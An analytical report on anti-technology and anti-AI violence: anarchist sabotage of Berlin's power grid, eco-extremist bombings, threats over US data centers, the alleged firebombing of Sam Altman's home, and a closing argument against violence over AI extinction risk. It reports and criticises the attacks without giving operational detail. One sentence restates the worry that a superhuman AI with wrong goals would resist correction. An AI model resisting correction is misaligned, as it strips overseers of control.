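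Three groups of extremists oppose technology for different reasons. Insurrectionary anarchists want small groups to attack the state and capitalism now instead of waiting for a mass movement, and they think a technological elite is building a "prison-society". Eco-extremists see technology and wild nature as enemies in a war that only one can survive. They side with nature, expect no better future for humanity, and want revenge on the "hypercivilized", a term they apply to almost everyone. Eco-fascists believe that technology cuts the white race off from its ancestral land.

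These beliefs affect whom they are willing to hurt. According to Lubrano, the anarchists mostly attack property and usually avoid killing, while eco-extremists advocate indiscriminate violence. Eco-fascists share the wider far right's readiness for mass murder. Lubrano's example is the 2019 shooting in El Paso, Texas, but that hardly counts as an attack on technology, because the gunman was targeting Hispanic shoppers.

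### From CLODO to the eco-extremists

The French group CLODO, whose name stands for a committee to "liquidate or subvert" computers, attacked computer companies and government computer offices around Toulouse from 1980 to 1983. Its targets included Philips, the American firm Sperry-Univac and the computer center of the local prefecture. The attacks apparently hurt nobody. The members said that they worked in computing and objected to the use of computers to keep files on people and control them. They also called the computer a tool in the hands of the powerful, which suggests they thought it could have served other people and was not entirely beyond reform. The police never identified the members.

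Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who lived in a cabin in Montana, worked alone and mailed or planted 16 bombs. The three people he killed were the owner of a computer store, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist. That choice of victims makes sense only if anyone who helps the technological system run counts as part of it. In 1995 he offered to stop killing if a major newspaper printed his manifesto, and *The Washington Post* printed it that September with the FBI's support. His brother recognized the ideas and the phrasing, and FBI agents arrested Kaczynski on April 3, 1996. He pleaded guilty in 1998, avoiding a possible death sentence, and died in prison in 2023.

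Kaczynski's writings still have readers in very different circles. Anders Breivik, the far-right terrorist who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, copied passages from the manifesto into his own, changing some words to suit his politics. The man arrested in Rome over alleged attack plans, 30 years to the day after Kaczynski's arrest, ran an Instagram account called Nature_Pilled with more than 200,000 followers, Lubrano reports. He allegedly used it to encourage violence, but hardly any of his followers can have been potential bombers.

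The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) began in England in 1992 and became best known for arson in the United States. Under its guidelines, members were to inflict economic damage on those who profited from destroying nature and take every precaution against harming people or animals. In 1998 ELF members burned buildings at the Vail ski resort in Colorado, which was expanding into forest that might have sheltered lynx, causing about $12 million in damage. In 2001 they burned a research center at the University of Washington because they believed, wrongly, that a scientist there was genetically engineering poplar trees. The ELF killed no one. Its members fought particular developments such as ski runs, logging and modified crops, though some also wanted industrial society to end.

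The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) had no membership list for the police to seize, but its cells were groups of friends who knew a lot about each other. One member agreed to record conversations with the others for the FBI. In 2007 a federal court in Oregon sentenced ten people to terms of roughly 3 to 13 years, and ELF attacks became rare.

Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, a network with no rule against hurting people, appeared in Mexico in 2011, when a parcel bomb wounded two professors at a technical university near Mexico City. It later claimed the fatal shooting that November of the biotechnologist Ernesto Méndez Salinas, which seems to be the killing that Lubrano describes as that of a nanotechnology scientist. In 2017, groups using the name in Chile sent a parcel bomb to the home of Óscar Landerretche, the head of the state copper company Codelco, who survived. Two years later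 the network claimed a bomb at a bus stop in Santiago that injured five people, none of whom had any evident connection with building technology. Lubrano thinks the network's activity has declined in recent years but does not describe any arrest or split that ended it.

### Power cables and building sites in Europe

Anarchists in and around Berlin have used the name Vulkangruppe ("Volcano Group") since 2011. Lubrano attributes to them at least 13 attacks on railways, power lines and other infrastructure. In March 2024 an attack on the power supply to Tesla's factory in Grünheide, outside Berlin, stopped production for several days. Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros.

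A lack of effective legal channels does not explain the Grünheide attack well, because lawful opponents were winning at the time. Two weeks earlier, after a long campaign over forest and groundwater, residents had voted by almost two to one against letting the factory expand. The vote was not binding, and the council later approved a smaller expansion that May.

The Vulkangruppe's attack on Berlin's power cables on January 3, 2026, affected far more people. *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (Frymark) reports that about 100,000 people and 74 care homes lost power. It was the city's longest power cut since 1945, and it came in freezing weather. Two days after the attack, two-thirds of the affected households still had no electricity, and engineers completed a temporary repair only on January 7. The group titled its statement "Cutting Off the Rulers' Power", according to DW (2026).

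The statement complained of AI's "insatiable" demand for energy and called the attack self-defense against the destruction of the planet, as Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* (2026) reported. The growth of AI probably did not cause the attack, but it gave people using the Vulkangruppe's name a new argument for sabotage. They had been sabotaging infrastructure for more than a decade before AI's electricity use became a public issue, and the statement was also about fossil fuels.

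The police have made slow progress. Mandurino's *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (2026) cites a newspaper report that Germany's federal police had identified suspects in the January attack by July but released no details about them. It also describes the investigation of a September 2025 attack that cut off power to about 50,000 homes and businesses around the Adlershof technology park in Berlin and did up to €70 million of damage. Police suspect four people aged 28 to 36 and searched 17 homes and other premises in March 2026. The suspects went to court to get back the phones and other devices police had seized. dpa-AFX's *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026) reported that police and prosecutors were still investigating the four a year after the attack.

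Other anarchist cells attacked places where new technology was being built or used. In November 2025, a cell started a fire at the site in Meudon, which was to supply the dense power and cooling that AI training needs. On April 7, 2026, attackers used incendiary devices at the construction site of a technology center for the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, Italy. The same day, others attacked electrical facilities near Bourges, in central France, that supply arms factories. Anarchist cells claimed both April attacks and denounced the links between technology, research and war. Lubrano, whose analysis appeared a month after the April attacks, mentions no injuries or arrests in any of the three cases.

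Only the Meudon attack was aimed directly at AI. The people behind all three attacks objected to war and the arms industry, so a pause in AI development would probably not have satisfied them.

### Arson against Tesla

In spring 2025, a call to attack Tesla titled "Welcome Spring, Burn a Tesla" circulated on anarchist blogs. Attacks on dealerships followed in Toulouse, Lyon, Rome, Berlin, Dresden and other European cities. In Rome, a fire destroyed 17 cars. Anarchists had targeted the company before Elon Musk joined the US government. Lubrano lists a 2023 attack in Frankfurt as well as the one at Grünheide.

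By spring 2025, Musk was cutting federal agencies for President Trump, and a much larger, lawful campaign called Tesla Takedown was urging people to sell their Teslas and Tesla shares and to picket showrooms. The campaign described itself as nonviolent and organized protests at more than 200 locations on March 29, 2025. In the United States, people also burned Teslas and charging stations, and the attorney general called the attacks domestic terrorism.

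The overlap harmed the lawful protesters because it let officials and the company talk about arson and picketing as if they were one campaign. It also made the anarchists look more numerous than they were, because a fire with no statement could seem like part of their campaign even if the person who lit it had never heard of insurrectionary anarchism.

### Why infrastructure, and why people

Lubrano finds different reasoning behind attacks on infrastructure and attacks on people. These groups target infrastructure because they see technology as one machine that depends on it, so damage to the power supply should affect everything else. Some extremists hope that enough damage will hasten the collapse of industrial civilization, which analysts call accelerationism. The belief that technology is one machine also lets attackers treat almost any cable as a worthwhile target.

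The theory gives them a reason to overlook the people they hurt. An attack on the power supply in Grenoble, France, in 2022 was aimed at two microelectronics companies but cut off thousands of people and hundreds of other businesses. An arson attack during the 2025 Cannes Film Festival affected about 160,000 homes. Anarchists who believe in avoiding casualties took a serious risk in Berlin in January when they cut the power to dozens of care homes, which relied on nurses, soldiers and emergency generators to prevent deaths.

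People who attack scientists and executives hope to persuade by example, a tactic anarchists have called "propaganda of the deed" since the 19th century. They want to show that the people in charge are vulnerable and that one person can act against them. In 2012 members of Italy's Informal Anarchist Federation shot the head of a nuclear engineering company in the leg, and a court later imprisoned two men for it. Such attacks do little to the technology, because a company can replace its chief executive. Their success depends on how the public reacts, and most people who hear about a shooting sympathize with the victim.

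An attack can be meant both to disrupt infrastructure and to attract attention. The saboteurs who disrupted French railways in 2024 chose the opening day of the Olympics, when much of the world was watching.

### Copying through claims of responsibility

Most of these groups have no leader. Lubrano uses the term "leaderless resistance" for attacks by individuals or small cells that decide for themselves what to do. Anarchists reject leaders on principle, while eco-fascists and eco-extremists have mostly adopted the method because it makes them harder to catch. Cells that never meet learn what others are doing from claims of responsibility. These statements, posted on sympathetic websites after an attack, name the target, give the reason and often call on readers to do the same. Anyone can then adopt the reasoning, and even the group's name, much as workers in several counties signed their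 letters "Ned Ludd".

An attack in Berlin in October 2026 is probably an example. During the night of October 4 to 5, someone set fire to power cables in a business park in the Marzahn district. Later on October 5, a group calling itself Kinder des Zorns ("Children of Wrath") claimed the fire on the website Indymedia. *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin* (Steinmüller, 2026) reports that this was apparently the group's first claim under that name. The group named three companies as targets, all of which make products with both civilian and military uses. The fire cut power to 19 businesses, including at least 16 that the group had not named.

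Kohler and Vallendar (2026), two politicians from the far-right AfD party, asked the Berlin government about the case in *Linksextremistischer Brandanschlag auf die Stromversorgung in der Nacht zum 5. Oktober 2026*. They wrote in the preface that the claim of responsibility explicitly refers to the January attack. The government answered that the power had been off for 106 minutes, that it suspected a left-wing motive, and that it had no information linking the group to the Vulkangruppe. The claim does not show whether a new cell copied the January attack or members of an existing one chose a new name.

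In February 2026, on the opening day of the Milan-Cortina Winter Olympics, saboteurs disrupted railway lines around Bologna. An anarchist blog then effectively claimed responsibility and called the event the "Games of Shame", according to Prima Pagina News' *Olimpiadi 2026, anarchici rivendicano sabotaggi ai treni* (2026). Both the timing and the blog's complaints about policing recalled the 2024 sabotage in France.

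When a campaign has no leaders, nobody can stop it or enforce its rules. The ELF's press officers could publish the guideline against hurting people, but they could not check whether a cell followed it. A government that wants to negotiate cannot find anyone whose promise would bind the other cells. Anyone can post a claim of responsibility, so groups can take credit for accidents or other people's crimes.

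### Europol's figures and the "left-wing" label

Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) gives the number of completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks that member states reported.

| Year | All terrorist attacks | Left-wing and anarchist | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 120 | 32 | 27% |
| 2024 | 58 | 21 | 36% |
| 2025 | 45 | 12 | 27% |

Lubrano cites Europol for shares of 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. These almost exactly match the table's figures for 2023 and 2024, so he seems to have dated them a year late. The table's 2023 share is also a little misleading, because France included 26 separatist attacks from 2021 and 2022 in that year's total. Without them, the left-wing and anarchist share would be 34%.

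Europol's count of left-wing and anarchist attacks fell by more than half in two years, but it is a poor measure of whether anti-technology violence is escalating. Each country decides which cases to report as terrorism. In 2025 Italy reported 11 of the 12 attacks and Greece reported the other one. Germany and France reported none, so the total excludes the Adlershof and Meudon cases. The attacks that were counted were not mainly about technology either. Seven of the ten claims of responsibility expressed hostility to Israel, Zionism or Jews, and Europol mentions anti-technology positions only in a list of additional issues.

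Whether anti-technology violence is left-wing has become a political question. Germany's domestic intelligence agencies attribute sabotage of power and rail lines to left-wing extremists, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Gezielte Angriffe auf Stromnetz*. Kai Wegner, then Berlin's mayor, said of the January attack, "This isn't just arson or sabotage. It's terrorism" (Nöstlinger, 2026, *Left-wing group claims responsibility for sabotage causing Berlin blackout*). A 2026 US counterterrorism strategy makes far-left terrorism a top priority and describes Europe as an incubator of terrorism.

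Lubrano objects to that strategy because anarchist attacks rarely injure anyone and because people with other ideologies, or none, also attack technology. Europol's data support the first point. Terrorists killed six people in the EU in 2025, five in jihadist attacks and one in a right-wing attack. Left-wing and anarchist attacks had no victims, but Europol adds that some countries noticed a growing willingness to treat certain individuals as legitimate targets.

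Lubrano's second point holds better in some places than in others. In Europe, anarchists claimed nearly all of the recent attacks he describes, and his evidence for far-right involvement there is largely the fires at 5G masts, most of which remain unexplained. The label does not fit in the Americas. Individualists Tending Towards the Wild despises the left's hopes for a better society, and the men accused or suspected in the Altman and Indianapolis cases had no known ties to anarchist groups. People in all these milieus read Kaczynski, whose manifesto opens with a long attack on leftists.

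## Threats and attacks over data centers

In the United States, most people who fight a data center do it at public meetings and under their own names, and they often win. A few people have threatened officials, and someone fired a gun at a councilman's home.

### How a data center gets approved

The details vary by state, but a project in a typical American county goes through roughly these steps:

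1. A developer picks a site, usually near a high-voltage power line, and buys an option on the land. It often uses a new company whose name gives no clue to who will occupy the building.
2. The developer asks the utility for power and talks to county staff about roads, water and taxes. It may ask officials to sign confidentiality agreements first.
3. Planning staff check the zoning. If it already allows data centers, the developer can build "by right", which means that staff approve the plans and elected officials don't vote. Otherwise the developer applies for a rezoning or a special permit.
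4. The county publishes a notice and writes to the nearest landowners. A planning commission, usually made up of appointees, holds a hearing and makes a recommendation.
5. The elected council or county board holds its own hearing and votes.
6. Officials vote separately on any local tax break, and the developer obtains its building permits and a power contract.

Residents often first hear of the project when the notice appears, a few weeks before the hearing. By then the developer may have been talking to the utility and county staff for a year.

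Developers want officials to sign confidentiality agreements because land prices rise once a plan becomes known, and officials agree because they fear losing the project to another county. Officials who sign may then be unable to tell constituents which company is coming or how much water it will use. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs, reports in *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) that undisclosed terms, tax incentives and confidentiality agreements have led to calls for more disclosure, and that some states now restrict the agreements.

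The hearing may also be the wrong place to raise people's main concerns. A council deciding on a rezoning considers land use, such as noise, traffic and the distance from houses. A resident may spend three minutes at the microphone on electricity bills, but the council doesn't set them. State utility commissions usually decide who pays for new power lines.

People also argue over tax breaks for data centers. A county may forgo years of property tax on a building that will employ few people once it is finished, and a state may exempt the servers from sales tax without any local vote. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* describes lawmakers as increasingly doubtful that the subsidies are worth it.

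By-right approval shuts residents out the most, because there may be no hearing to attend. Prince William County in Virginia, which already has many data centers, was moving to end by-right approval in September 2026, according to *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026).

### How often opponents win

Data Center Watch counts the projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed and the groups opposing them. In the table below, the spring 2025 figures come from its update for that quarter and from S&P Global, the early 2026 figures from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, and the spring 2026 figures from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

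| Quarter | Projects blocked or delayed | Estimated value | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | at least 188 |
| January–March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | 833 |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

There were 396 groups at the end of 2025. The number more than doubled in early 2026 and then hardly grew. The groups were active in every state except Hawaii.

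These figures combine blocked and delayed projects, so a two-month delay counts the same as a cancellation. The dollar amounts are the estimated value of whole projects, not actual losses. Data Center Watch also sells its detailed reports, which gives it some incentive to make the risk look large. It still says on the current version of its page about early 2026 that the number of groups more than doubled, but it leaves out the totals.

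Local measures on data centers have also multiplied. *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) cites a tracker that had recorded 28 by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later. The total includes ordinary regulations as well as moratoria, which are temporary bans on new projects. By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) reported in October that local governments in California alone had passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans since June.

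Some places restricted data centers before anyone had proposed building one there. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, banned new data centers through 2031 out of concern for its water supply. Woodford County became the first in Kentucky to ban them permanently.

In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters in dozens of cities approved restrictions or bans on data centers, according to AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026).

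Opponents have won in court too. In December 2023, Prince William County, Virginia, rezoned land beside a Civil War battlefield for an enormous data center complex. Nearby residents and the American Battlefield Trust sued, and a judge voided the rezoning because the county had not given proper notice of the hearing. The state Court of Appeals upheld that decision in March 2026, and both developers gave up. The county had spent more than $1.7 million defending the proposal, according to the University of Florida.

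All this suggests that opponents of data centers do have legal options. But a ban in Kentucky doesn't help someone in another state whose council has just approved a project, and a moratorium on new projects usually doesn't stop one that already has its permits. In some places, state governments have also been less responsive than local ones. *The Data Center Debate Coming to Your Statehouse*, a notice from the advocacy group Data Center Working Group, says that proposals for more transparency and protection for ratepayers repeatedly failed in Virginia and Georgia. It also reports that nine governors or governors-elect have promised or begun a pause.

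Many opponents also have no local decision to influence. Only 8% of Americans who oppose data centers live near one, according to an advisory firm's report covered by Fortune (2026). Someone who objects to the whole AI industry may have no hearing to attend in their own county, and would gain little if a neighboring county refused a permit.

People can feel powerless even while their side is winning. *We Won A Battle In The Data Center War* (Lansing, 2026), an article celebrating the midterm results, says that communities "are consistently made to feel powerless". That may be how they feel, since a resident who learned of a project three weeks before the vote may not know or care that opponents elsewhere have stopped dozens of other projects.

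### The Indianapolis shooting and threats elsewhere

The shooting at Ron Gibson's home on April 6, 2026, is the clearest case of violence against an American official over a data center. A note opposing data centers was left at the scene. The first reports named no suspect, and the note doesn't show whether the shooter lived nearby, had attended a hearing or had tried to stop the project lawfully.

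Opponents of data centers still had lawful ways to respond. In the same month, organizers with a group called the Black Church Coalition warned that Gibson and other councilors who went against their constituents on data centers could expect a fight at the next election. By December the issue was fueling campaigns against several of them, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026). The city votes in 2027. Elections are the usual remedy for unpopular council decisions, though a slow one if construction begins first.

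*Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against officials elsewhere. Gizchina's *Rising Tensions* (2026) reports that a township treasurer in Michigan resigned in tears at a public meeting after death threats over a large project. It also reports that a city in Kansas received so many death threats that it moved in-person comments online. Gizchina is a gadget news site and names neither place, so these accounts are weaker evidence than the Indianapolis case.

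If the Kansas account is right, the threats deprived lawful opponents of the chance to face their council in person. A few anonymous messages can do this even if the senders never intended to hurt anyone, because a small city has few ways to tell which threats are serious.

*Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police have arrested scores of people who protested at local meetings or defied the officials running them. In the Kansas city, Gizchina reports, police had just arrested a teacher for clapping during a hearing. Clapping may break the rules of a meeting, but it threatens nobody. Counting such arrests as threats makes the opposition look more dangerous than it is. People who see a neighbor led away for applauding may also conclude that the hearing was a formality.

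In some cases data centers are only one grievance among several. Gizchina reports that in June the FBI stopped an alleged plot to attack a White House event with explosive drones. According to court papers, the group was angry partly about data centers' use of local water. Because the alleged target was a White House event, the group presumably had aims beyond water policy, and it would be a mistake to treat the plot mainly as a data center case.

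### Why local officials are exposed

Council members vote in public, and the minutes record how each member voted. Most councils require members to live in the area they represent, so an angry resident may already know where a member lives. Few members have any security, and many hold another job.

The company is much harder to find. Its name may not appear on the application, and its managers may live in another state. Local officials are then the only people residents can name and reach. If those officials have signed a confidentiality agreement, they have to answer for a project whose details they can't discuss. But a council can usually refuse a rezoning, unlike a caseworker who passes on a computer's decision, so it is reasonable to blame council members for their votes, though threatening them is a crime.

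Gizchina cites unnamed experts who say the anger is moving to local officials because technology executives have improved their security. Such target substitution may explain some threats, but the Indianapolis shooting is poor evidence for it, because Gibson had backed the project himself. The shooting also came four days before the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home, so it can't have been a reaction to any security that Altman added after that attack.

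To show substitution, an investigator would need evidence that an attacker had considered a better protected target and given it up. A simpler explanation for most of what is known is that local officials make the decision people are angry about and have no guards.

### Vandalism in Montreal

In mid-September 2026, vandals smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. They also damaged an AI company's building nearby. Police told reporters that about ten people seemed to have been involved. Officers questioned a 25-year-old woman found near the scene and released her without conditions, Wilkins reports.

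One slogan on the walls was "burn the data centers". Mila was an odd target for it, because the institute is known for research, not for running the giant data centers that opponents want to stop. Its founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is also one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could endanger humanity. The vandals may have known this and considered anyone in AI research a fair target, or they may have picked the building only because it had AI in its name.

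Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, use the Mila graffiti as an example of a wider confusion. They argue that "AI" refers to so many things, from chatbots to surveillance cameras to imagined superintelligence, that protesters often leave unclear what they are against. They think this helps AI companies, because it makes AI seem like one unstoppable force and draws attention away from the people who decide what to build. The argument is persuasive about the slogans but applies less well to residents at zoning hearings, who usually object to a particular building, its site and the amount of water it would use.

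Nothing in the police account supports Wilkins's reading of the vandalism as a sign that people will take matters into their own hands when elected officials ignore them. Nobody has shown that the vandals had petitioned anyone, and a call to burn data centers is more like the statements of the European anarchists than the demands of a residents' group. Luccioni also photographed the words "Social war on the smart city" beside an anarchist symbol on a Montreal building. The slogan suggests that anarchists in the city have taken up the subject, though it doesn't show who attacked Mila.

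### The explosion in Mesa

Early on June 21, 2026, an improvised explosive went off at an electrical substation in Mesa, Arizona, and started a fire. Prosecutors allege that a 23-year-old man had broken in and was trying to damage the equipment. He was badly burned and called 911. Nobody else was hurt, and the damage came to nearly $148,000.

The county attorney announced on November 24 that a grand jury had indicted a Maricopa County man over an explosion at a Mesa utility substation. The five felony charges are arson, burglary, criminal damage and two counts of misconduct involving weapons. He is in jail on a $1 million bond, and his trial is set for March 10, 2027, according to *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* (Rossmann, 2026).

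The case attracted attention as a possible attack on AI because the substation supplies a nearby data center, but nobody has publicly established a motive. Neither Rossmann nor Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) gives one. The Focal News article adds that the FBI took part in the investigation and that the accused man did not work for the utility. Corrado (2026), in *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*, likewise describes only what he allegedly did. None of the charges requires prosecutors to prove a motive, so it might remain unknown even if he is convicted.

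People attack substations for different reasons. On Christmas Day 2022, two men damaged four substations near Tacoma, Washington, and cut power to thousands of customers so that they could burgle a business. Neo-Nazis have plotted attacks on the grid, hoping to cause social collapse. Until evidence of a motive appears, the Mesa explosion should count as an attack on the power supply rather than on AI.

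### Claims of foreign influence

President Trump has called opposition to data centers a "China PR thing". Experts consider this exaggerated, the fact-checking site PolitiFact reported on September 23, 2026 (listed in Data Center Watch's briefing). *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) also quotes Trump as saying that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor".

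China could plausibly be trying to inflame opposition to data centers in the United States. It competes with the United States in AI and would benefit if Americans built fewer data centers, and governments do try to inflame disputes in other countries. In 2018 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Russian accounts had posted thousands of times about American pipelines, fracking and climate policy. Those accounts did not create the opposition to the Dakota Access pipeline. The Standing Rock Sioux led that opposition because the route passed close to their reservation and its water supply.

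China is unlikely to be driving the opposition to data centers. People have sued their own county, spoken at hearings and voted for bans in places with very different politics. They complain about wells, noise and electricity bills, which they can check for themselves. The Annenberg survey also found that a majority of Americans oppose new data centers in their area, far more people than a covert campaign would be likely to persuade. Hostile posts alone would not show that China drives the opposition. Stronger evidence might include payments to local groups, or residents who took up the issue because of a Chinese campaign.

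Online petitions are easier to manipulate. One against a proposed project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures on Change.org in the spring of 2026, over a third of the signatures Data Center Watch counted on the site that quarter. People can sign from anywhere, so the total is weak evidence of what the project's neighbors want. It also doesn't show foreign involvement, since most Americans who oppose data centers live far from one.

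The attacks provide no better evidence for the claim, because no link to a foreign government appears in published accounts of the Indianapolis, Montreal or Mesa cases.

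## Fear of human extinction and the attacks on AI leaders

Unlike opponents of data centers, who usually object to a particular building, people who fear existential risk from AI object to the most advanced models, wherever the servers are. They tend to blame the few executives who decide to build those models. The best-documented attack on one of those executives is the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026.

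### The attack on Altman's home

Villalobos (2026), an FBI agent, sets out the federal allegations in *Criminal Complaint*, in a statement sworn three days after the attack. Daniel Moreno-Gama allegedly traveled from Texas and threw a lit firebomb at two neighboring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m., he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested him there.

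Officers found a three-part document on him. In the first part, titled "Your Last Warning", the writer says that he killed or attempted to kill Altman, and lists the names and addresses of people who appear to be AI executives, board members and investors. The second part discusses the danger of human extinction. The third is a letter to Altman in case he survived, telling him to take his survival as a divine sign and redeem himself. Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college the same day.

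The writer also says that because he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the document asked others to join his movement. If the prosecution is right, he wanted to kill one man and to get others to imitate him.

The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists eight state counts over the house and three over the headquarters. The two federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The firearm charge refers to the firebomb, because federal law classifies incendiary devices as firearms.

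Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that the prosecutor told the bail hearing he had spent weeks planning to kill Altman and that it was "frankly luck" nobody was hurt. His lawyer described him as a community college student with a job at a pizzeria and no criminal record, who had started seeing a psychiatrist in February for problems that included psychosis. She had earlier said that he is autistic and that prosecutors had overcharged him, according to PBS (2026). The judge accepted that he might be seriously ill but kept him in jail to protect the public.

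Both descriptions could be accurate, because a person can plan for weeks while psychotic. But the more his illness shaped his beliefs, the less his case shows about how fear of extinction affects other people.

In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the defendant's hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought she might be an accomplice (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. At a hearing on July 8, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which allows some defendants to receive treatment instead of going to trial. His lawyer said the defense was not seeking diversion for now, ABC7 San Francisco reported. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial.

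Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a gun near Altman's home. The Next Web (2026) called it the second security incident at the property in three days, but the gunfire was probably unrelated to the firebombing and does not seem to have been an attack on Altman. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that nothing indicated anyone had targeted the house. Police arrested a man and a woman for negligent discharge of a firearm, an offense that does not require aiming at anyone.

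### Threats to AI company staff

On April 15, five days after the firebombing, a man followed an employee through the doors of Anthropic's headquarters. He showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it and said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) describe it in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, using records seen by The Wall Street Journal. Their account does not establish whether the man was threatening the executive, had heard a threat or had imagined one.

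The same month, someone who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin its employees' children. He called this punishment for a theft he accused the company of committing, so his stated motive was not fear of extinction. San Francisco police have responded to several other threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Ellis and colleagues describe a surge in violent rhetoric and threats, but only one serious attempt at harm. Most people who make threats never carry them out, but employees can't know which ones will. A threat against someone's children also does harm even if the sender never acts on it.

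### The killing of Brian Thompson

On December 4, 2024, a gunman killed Brian Thompson, chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, on a Manhattan sidewalk. Police found the words "delay", "deny" and "depose" on ammunition at the scene, apparently a reference to the ways insurers avoid paying claims. Luigi Mangione, the man charged with the murder, pleaded not guilty. Many people online celebrated the killing, and supporters gave more than $1 million for his defense.

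Emerson College surveyed 1,000 registered voters later that month. Sixty-eight percent called the killer's actions unacceptable and 17% called them acceptable, but among voters aged 18 to 29, 41% called them acceptable and 40% unacceptable. This younger group probably had fewer than 200 people, so its margin of error would be at least seven points. Ryan Kennedy's interviews suggest that some who chose "acceptable" may have been expressing anger at insurers more than approval of murder. Even allowing generously for both problems, many people sympathized with the killer.

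If the killing influenced attacks over AI, it most likely did so through that sympathy. The complaint against health insurers has little to do with human extinction, but the case showed that someone who kills an unpopular executive may become a hero to strangers. Lubrano writes that Mangione reportedly inspired Moreno-Gama, who is said to have suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives in a podcast interview months before the firebombing. Such a remark shows that he knew of the case and approved, but not that the killing caused the firebombing.

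The attack on Altman's home could inspire others in the same way. Lubrano quotes an online comment that "this should be a nightly occurrence". Thompson's death also showed how little a company depends on one executive, since UnitedHealthcare had a new chief executive in less than two months.

### The argument for violence

Someone who wanted to justify an attack on an AI executive as a way to prevent extinction would need to defend four premises:

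1. AI will probably kill everyone.
2. Institutions will not stop it.
3. An attack would lower the risk.
4. Defense of others permits the attack.

The argument is somewhat persuasive because each premise resembles something reasonable people believe. Many serious researchers fear extinction, governments have been slow to act, and most people think a bystander may use force to stop a murder. But all four premises have to hold, and the later ones are weaker.

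People who think AI will probably kill everyone argue that companies are trying to build systems far more capable than humans, that nobody knows how to give such systems reliably safe goals, and that a system with the wrong goals would resist correction. Experts disagree about how likely this outcome is. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Both figures are far below 50%, though AI has advanced a great deal since then and the researchers may have changed their minds.

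This doesn't refute the argument, because a 5% chance of everyone dying would still be terrible. A person could replace "probably" with "possibly" and still make the argument, but they would then be proposing to kill somebody over a disaster that, by their own estimate, most likely won't happen.

Someone who accepts violence only as a last resort has to show that nothing lawful could still work. Governments have passed few binding limits on the most powerful models, and a frightened citizen has no obvious hearing to attend. But the claim that lawful means will fail is a prediction about politics over the coming years, and political opinion on AI has been moving quickly. Large majorities of Americans want safety standards, and since the attack on Altman's home, some of the industry's own leaders have called for a slowdown. By autumn, it would have been clear that anyone who decided in April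 that no one in power would ever take the problem seriously had been too pessimistic.

The weakest part of the argument for violence is the claim that an attack would lower the risk. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many planning to continue their work at Microsoft. He was back within five days. Even if he had left permanently, the researchers, money and computers would have remained, and so would OpenAI's competitors in the United States and China.

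An attacker might reply that the aim is to frighten the whole industry. Fear could make some people quit, but the most likely to leave are probably those who already have doubts about the work, and a worried public should want them inside the companies. Attacks also give companies more reason to keep secrets and politicians an excuse to treat peaceful critics as dangerous.

The enormous stakes of human extinction multiply the harm an attack could do as much as the good. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average, and raising it by the same amount would lead to eight deaths. Counting only the possible benefit would make almost any killing look worthwhile if it had the tiniest chance of helping. The case for an attack therefore depends on whether it would make extinction more or less likely. Nobody can measure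 an effect that small, but what is known about replacing executives and losing public support suggests that an attack would not help.

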